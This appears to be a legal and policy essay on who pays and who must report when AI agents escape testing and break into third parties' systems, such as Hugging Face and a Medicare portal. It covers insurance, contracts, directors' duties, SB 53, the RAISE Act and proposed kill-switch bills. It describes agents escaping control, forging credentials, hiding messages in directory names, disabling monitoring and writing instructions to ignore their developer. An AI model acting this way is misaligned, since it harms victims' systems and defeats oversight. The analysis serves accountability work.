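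Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's network. If the engineer forgot to check the network, section 533 does not stop the insurer from paying. The same is probably true if a colleague had warned her that the filter sometimes failed, because recklessness alone does not bar payment under that section. But if every recent run had ended in a break-in at the hospital, and the lab's leaders approved another run without fixing the fault, the insurer would have a strong reason to refuse to pay.

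An offence that the lab knowingly approved is the hardest to insure because the lab could choose when to cause the loss. Insurance spreads the cost of events that policyholders cannot predict, and a company that could insure its own crimes would have less reason to avoid them. The approval form would probably be the insurer's best evidence that the lab knowingly approved the offence. If an engineer attacked the hospital without her superiors' knowledge, an insurer could still cover the lab's liability as her employer.

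Many general liability policies require an accident, so an insurer might also argue that the policy doesn't apply because the agent's attack was deliberate. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument. A student had alleged abuse by a construction company's employee and accused the company of supervising him carelessly. The court held that the abuse could be an accident from the company's point of view. A lab that did not expect the attack could rely on the same reasoning.

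Section 533.5 of the Code matters more in California's lawsuit because it bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the Attorney General sues under the Unfair Competition Law. It also removes any duty to pay for defending that claim. In *Adir International v. Starr Indemnity* (2021), a federal appeal court applied the section to a retailer whose policy had promised to cover its defence. OpenAI would therefore have to pay any such penalty itself, even if it had only been careless. The section does not mention public nuisance, so cover for that claim would depend on the policy.

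A lab can also lose its insurance, even before anything goes wrong, if it doesn't tell the insurer what it knows. In California, an insurer can cancel a policy back to its start date if the buyer failed to disclose an important fact, even unintentionally. A lab that has repeatedly lost control of its agents should tell the insurer before it buys the policy, although this will probably raise the price.

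### Exclusions for AI

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to any use or development of AI. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The review counted filed wordings, so it does not show how many policies contain them.

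Small differences in a policy's wording can determine whether a claim is covered. Excluding claims "for" harm by AI is narrower than excluding claims "arising out of" AI-generated output. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to write the firewall rules for a test of ordinary software, and the software escapes through a mistake in those rules. The broader exclusion might apply even though no AI model attacked anybody.

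Some insurers sell special AI policies, but these can have gaps too. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. That would suit a finished product better than an experimental model that a lab keeps changing. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could leave out every leading model.

Cyber insurance developed in much the same way, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Older policies covered hacking because they did not mention it. Insurers then excluded it, and a separate market grew up to cover it. AI insurance may follow the same path, but a lab could lose its old cover before it can buy a good replacement.

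### Whether insurance should be compulsory

The leading labs have little insurance compared with the losses they might cause. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for losses above that (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). This is called self-insurance, and it protects victims only as long as the money lasts. It could work for Anthropic, which had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, but it would not work for a small external evaluator.

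Governments could require labs and evaluators to buy insurance. The October congressional panel that Keith reported on discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which has applied to American nuclear power since 1957. It requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses.

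The pool would be harder to create for AI, because the United States has more than 90 large reactors but only a few leading labs. Five labs would each have to promise $3.2 billion to match it. The panellists also noted that insurers would struggle to set a price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. One flaw could then cause accidents at several labs at once, when each was supposed to help pay for the others' accidents. A cap could also leave victims to bear any losses above it.

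A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not need a pool of this size. Requiring ordinary liability insurance would help such victims more, especially when a small evaluator is at fault. Legislators would have to specify whether the insurance covers deliberate acts. They could follow Britain's compulsory motor insurance arrangements, which compensate people whom a driver has deliberately injured and let whoever pays seek to recover the money from the driver. Compulsory insurance would still not help a victim with no valid legal claim against the lab.

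### How contracts move the loss

Companies that work together on a test can agree in advance who will pay for any losses it causes. They can use an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss, and a liability cap, which limits how much one party can claim from the other.

Suppose an evaluator leaves a test network online and the lab's agent causes $5 million of recoverable harm to a hospital. Their contract caps the evaluator's liability to the lab at $500,000, but the cap does not reduce the hospital's claim because the hospital never signed the contract. If a court holds both companies responsible for the whole loss, the hospital can collect all $5 million from the lab, which can recover only $500,000 from the evaluator.

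AI companies also use contracts to shift losses to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An evaluator should check whether such terms apply to its account. A lab that tests its own model can't shift losses this way, because the test involves no customer.

Anthropic has told investors that its contractual limits on liability may be insufficient or unenforceable when an agent acts autonomously, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents*. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. These protect the companies that receive them but could cost Anthropic far more than it earned from the contracts.

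Contracts also cannot remove the risk of a planned offence. Under California's Civil Code, a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows, when acting, that the act is unlawful. If a lab asked an evaluator to attack a hospital and promised to pay the evaluator's fines, the evaluator could not enforce the promise.

### What directors owe to investors

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, a duty named after *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting important risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore the risks reported through it. Shareholders normally enforce the duty by suing on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company.

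These claims rarely succeed, because directors are not liable for merely making poor decisions. The *Caremark* judge called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law. Courts have been more receptive when the risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice-cream company after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 another court allowed a claim over the Boeing board's oversight of aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

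A shareholder could argue that controlling agents is as central to an AI lab as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. The argument would be weak if the board received regular reports on escapes and responded to them, even badly. It would be stronger if the board received none after the summer of 2026, when every leading lab knew about the danger. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's board heard about the compromised server before the July attack.

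Directors who knowingly approve an offence are in a worse position. In a 2011 case about a mining company, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors cannot defend a deliberate crime by showing they expected it to be profitable. The company also cannot indemnify them for acting in bad faith, and their insurance may stop paying once a court makes a final finding that they committed a deliberate crime.

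Both labs are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty gives directors a reason to accept the cost of a pause, but it does not let a hospital sue them for failing to pause, because only stockholders can enforce it.

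### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's private information. The company warned that agents could break into computers or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible".

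Anthropic does not know whether the law will treat AI agents as products, services or something else, according to NDTV Profit, which cites a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also warned that its insurance might be insufficient. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company thinks even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic loss.

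Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common, so the warnings don't mean that Anthropic expects these losses. Buyers of the shares can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. American courts have also found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to disclose its four incidents.

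Like an approval record, the prospectus could be used after another escape as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the harm. But if Anthropic had not disclosed the risk, investors would have had a stronger claim against it.

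## What must be done after an incident

After an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the lab should stop the run, preserve the evidence, tell the victim, report to the authorities and publish an account. The lab can often say that nobody there knew about the intrusion before it was discovered. Once staff know, a court can judge what they do next as ordinary human conduct, so a lab with a good defence to a hacking charge may still have no defence to a claim that it kept quiet for a month.

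### Stopping the run and preserving the evidence

The lab should stop every run that shares a network or credentials with the one that went wrong. OpenAI began stopping its active ExploitGym runs on 19 July 2026, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In the meantime, its agents attacked the company's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stopping promptly also protects staff from being accused of knowingly letting an intrusion continue.

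Staff should cancel any credentials the agents created on the lab's systems. They should not go back into the victim's systems to repair the damage or see what the agents took. An engineer who did that without permission would be intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, even if she meant to help.

The lab should then switch off automatic deletion and keep the prompts, transcripts, network logs, staff messages, and an exact copy of the model and its settings. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An expert could later rerun a model preserved this way.

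American companies must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company deletes electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun.

Good records can also help the lab when accounts conflict. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company's own security alert led its staff to the attack, and they then notified Hugging Face. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked late or not at all. The logs and messages from July should show which is right.

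### Telling the victim

The lab should contact the victim as soon as it identifies them, even if it does not yet know everything the agent did. The victim needs the times of the intrusion, the accounts and flaws the agent used, and the location of any copied data. Hugging Face could not have found all of this in its own logs, because the agents had also stored stolen credentials on another company's platform.

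An attack is also harder to investigate when the victim does not know who carried it out. Lawyers at Foley Hoag, writing on Mondaq, note that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to open-weight models, which it could run on its own machines.

American negligence law generally requires anyone who creates a danger, even innocently, to take reasonable care to limit the harm. A quick warning meets that duty and reduces the damages the lab might owe. If the agent used a previously unknown software flaw, the lab should warn the software's maker too. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes OpenAI's package server, about one of the flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already committed the company to reporting flaws it discovers in other firms' software.

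OpenAI responded at very different speeds to the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | August (documented by the 12th) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Delay from first access | At most 10 days | 84 days |
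| Delay from OpenAI's discovery | About a day | At least 29 days |
| Public statements | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI admits on 6 October that its response was "not good enough" |

By the time OpenAI worked out what had happened, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. It was under no such pressure over Medicare. That may not fully explain why OpenAI handled the two incidents differently, because in August it was also busy investigating the July attack, but a short warning to the Australian government would have taken little time.

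OpenAI may not have monitored its agents carefully enough in the 55 days before 12 August. Its silence over the next 29 days is harder to defend, because its security team knew about the intrusion by then. If another attacker had used the same weakness in those weeks, the Australian government could have blamed the loss on that silence.

### Which authorities must be told

The table lists the main reporting duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

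| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that one occurred; 24 hours in similar urgent cases | The developer, to the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, to an appropriate authority |
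| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to property | Without undue delay | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Similar incidents, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | Labs that have signed the code, to the AI Office |
| EU and UK data protection law | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from becoming aware | The organisation responsible for the data, usually the victim, to the data protection authority |
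| US state breach laws | Theft of certain personal data | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | The data's owner, usually the victim, to the people affected and often the state |
| SEC rules | A material cybersecurity incident affecting a listed company's systems or information | Four business days from deciding that it is material | The listed company, usually the victim, to investors |

None of these rules clearly requires a lab to notify a company whose systems its agent has broken into. Under the AI laws, the lab reports to a public authority, while the data-breach and SEC rules mostly make the victim responsible for disclosing the breach. The victim's deadlines generally start only when it discovers the breach, so if the lab doesn't tell the victim, the people whose data the agent took may also be warned later. The Foley Hoag lawyers think it is unclear whether a company must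 notify anyone when its AI causes a breach on someone else's systems.

The SEC rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face in July because neither was a listed company. Meta and Google are listed, so they would have to report an agent's takeover of their own servers if it mattered enough to investors.

The deadlines in the two state laws also start at different times. California's runs from when the incident is discovered. According to the governor's memo quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A lab that investigates slowly may therefore get more time in New York, although the nominal deadline there is shorter.

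Neither law would help a victim much in court. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and victims cannot sue under it, according to IRMI. External evaluators that do not develop frontier models have no duty to report incidents under SB 53, but the state must give the public a way to report them.

### Whether the 2026 incidents were reportable

Most of the 2026 incidents probably fell outside SB 53, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a serious kind. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, covers:

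- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

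This wording avoids much of the difficulty of applying hacking law to agents. Nobody has to show that an employee intended the theft, because the test is whether the conduct would have been theft if a person had done it. A cyberattack counts without that comparison. Market manipulation is not on the list, so manipulation by a trading agent would count only if the agent evaded control or its conduct also amounted to theft.

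The high thresholds exclude almost all of the 2026 incidents. No one is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests that any victim lost close to $1 billion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", which excludes most near misses.

The deception category is the only one that might cover the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents hid messages in directory names and forged administrator credentials. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" supports the argument that the attack showed an increased catastrophic risk. If the category applies and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The public cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

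OpenAI could point to an exception in the reporting rule, which covers deception only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a lab might have to report every test that successfully tempted a model to deceive its developer, and would have a reason to run fewer. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on a target program, not on OpenAI's own controls, so the exception probably does not cover the escape. It would fit Anthropic's deliberately misconfigured hacking task much better.

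The first three intrusions by Anthropic's models were probably not reportable, since the models seem to have believed they were inside the exercise and were not deceiving Anthropic. The Medicare intrusion is not clearly reportable either, because the agent got round the portal's barriers but is not known to have deceived OpenAI. The incidents in which agents disabled monitoring during internal use at OpenAI are more likely to be reportable, because those agents were not being evaluated.

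The results would probably be similar under the RAISE Act from 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same deception category with the same exception. But the law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A lab could argue that this excludes a research model that it trains and runs only in California, even if the model attacks a company in New York.

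The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the July attack better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring deaths or enormous losses. Its five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the research model was never on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was, and OpenAI reports that its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The code is a poor fit for less serious misconduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an agent-filled German wiki does not fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

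### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal reporting duty and let the government order a lab to shut down a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that each took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

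If the Department of Homeland Security found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

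The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and a hacking benchmark is a structured test. The government could argue that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not set that condition for other structured testing. The bill also covers only companies that make the technology available to third parties, and OpenAI had not made its research model available to anyone else. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack, which may explain these gaps.

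The bill's prospects were uncertain from the start. Thubron reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that several AI safety groups supported it, but that the Trump administration had warned that overly restrictive rules could weaken America against China. Congress is not known to have voted on the bill, which has the same January deadline as the AI Agent Accountability Act.

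### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI adopted its own rules on 16 September, after Reuters reported that the company had known about its agents' takeover of the German wiki and kept quiet. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 business days if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice first, but can hold back details for security or legal reasons. An employee who thinks the reviewers have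 wrongly kept a case secret can appeal to senior leaders.

The slow track would cover the incidents that matter most to outsiders. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare intrusion under this framework, the 12-day period would have ended on 28 August, but the case would probably have qualified for more time. Delaying publication is reasonable if it gives a victim time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

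OpenAI published six cases on the same day, the earliest from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions in its own summaries to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. NDTV reports that OpenAI did not present the cases as a complete account or as evidence of how often such behaviour happens.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI both applies the criteria and decides the appeals. OpenAI has promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. If it ignored this promise, regulators could call the promise misleading, which gives the framework some legal force. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy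 window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

### Whether liability discourages candour

Publishing a report of an incident helps other labs find their own, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic, but it can also help a claimant. OpenAI wrote in August that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A claimant could use that statement to argue that a known precaution would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents.

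Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of liability discourages labs from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on the labs to discover those risks. California's lawsuit, for example, relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents over 80 times, but a lab with worse monitoring might have counted only five.

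Secrecy has risks too. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and cites this as a reason for suing. Outsiders may also reveal what a lab has hidden. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the intrusion into RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them publicly.

Concealing an incident can be a crime even when the incident is not. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Uber's former security chief for obstructing an FTC investigation. Hackers had stolen data from Uber while the FTC was examining the company's security. He arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A lab that hid an agent's intrusion from the FTC's current investigation could face the same charge, even if nobody had intended the intrusion.

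These penalties mostly deter a lab from hiding what it has found. They give it much less reason to search its logs, because a lab that never searches has nothing to conceal. A lab that stays silent may also go undetected if the victim has not noticed the intrusion, and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's first three cases apparently had not.

Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for liability but proposes changing how claimants prove it. If a model behaved much as a criminal would, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the lab was careless. Labs would then gain less by not investigating, because claimants would need fewer of the lab's records and the lab would want records showing that it had taken care. He also wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make labs investigate risks properly.

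Employees can expose incidents that their managers would prefer to ignore. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to regulators or their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act has no such protection.

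Legislators could also stop claimants and prosecutors from using a lab's report against it. American aviation has a limited version of this protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes are not covered.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed by Moran, would give developers seven days to report behaviour such as evading oversight or seeking unauthorised access. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. No one could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Victims and prosecutors could still rely on evidence they obtained independently, so the developer would remain liable for the incident.

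If the bill had been in force and applied to OpenAI, the company would probably have had to report the late-May warning signs by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use in court, which gives labs less reason to be frank in them.

The weakness of Moran's approach is that a lab could gain the protection by telling the government what its agent had done, without telling the hospital or company whose systems the agent had broken into. The protection would be easier to justify if it applied only to labs that had also promptly told the victim and preserved the logs.
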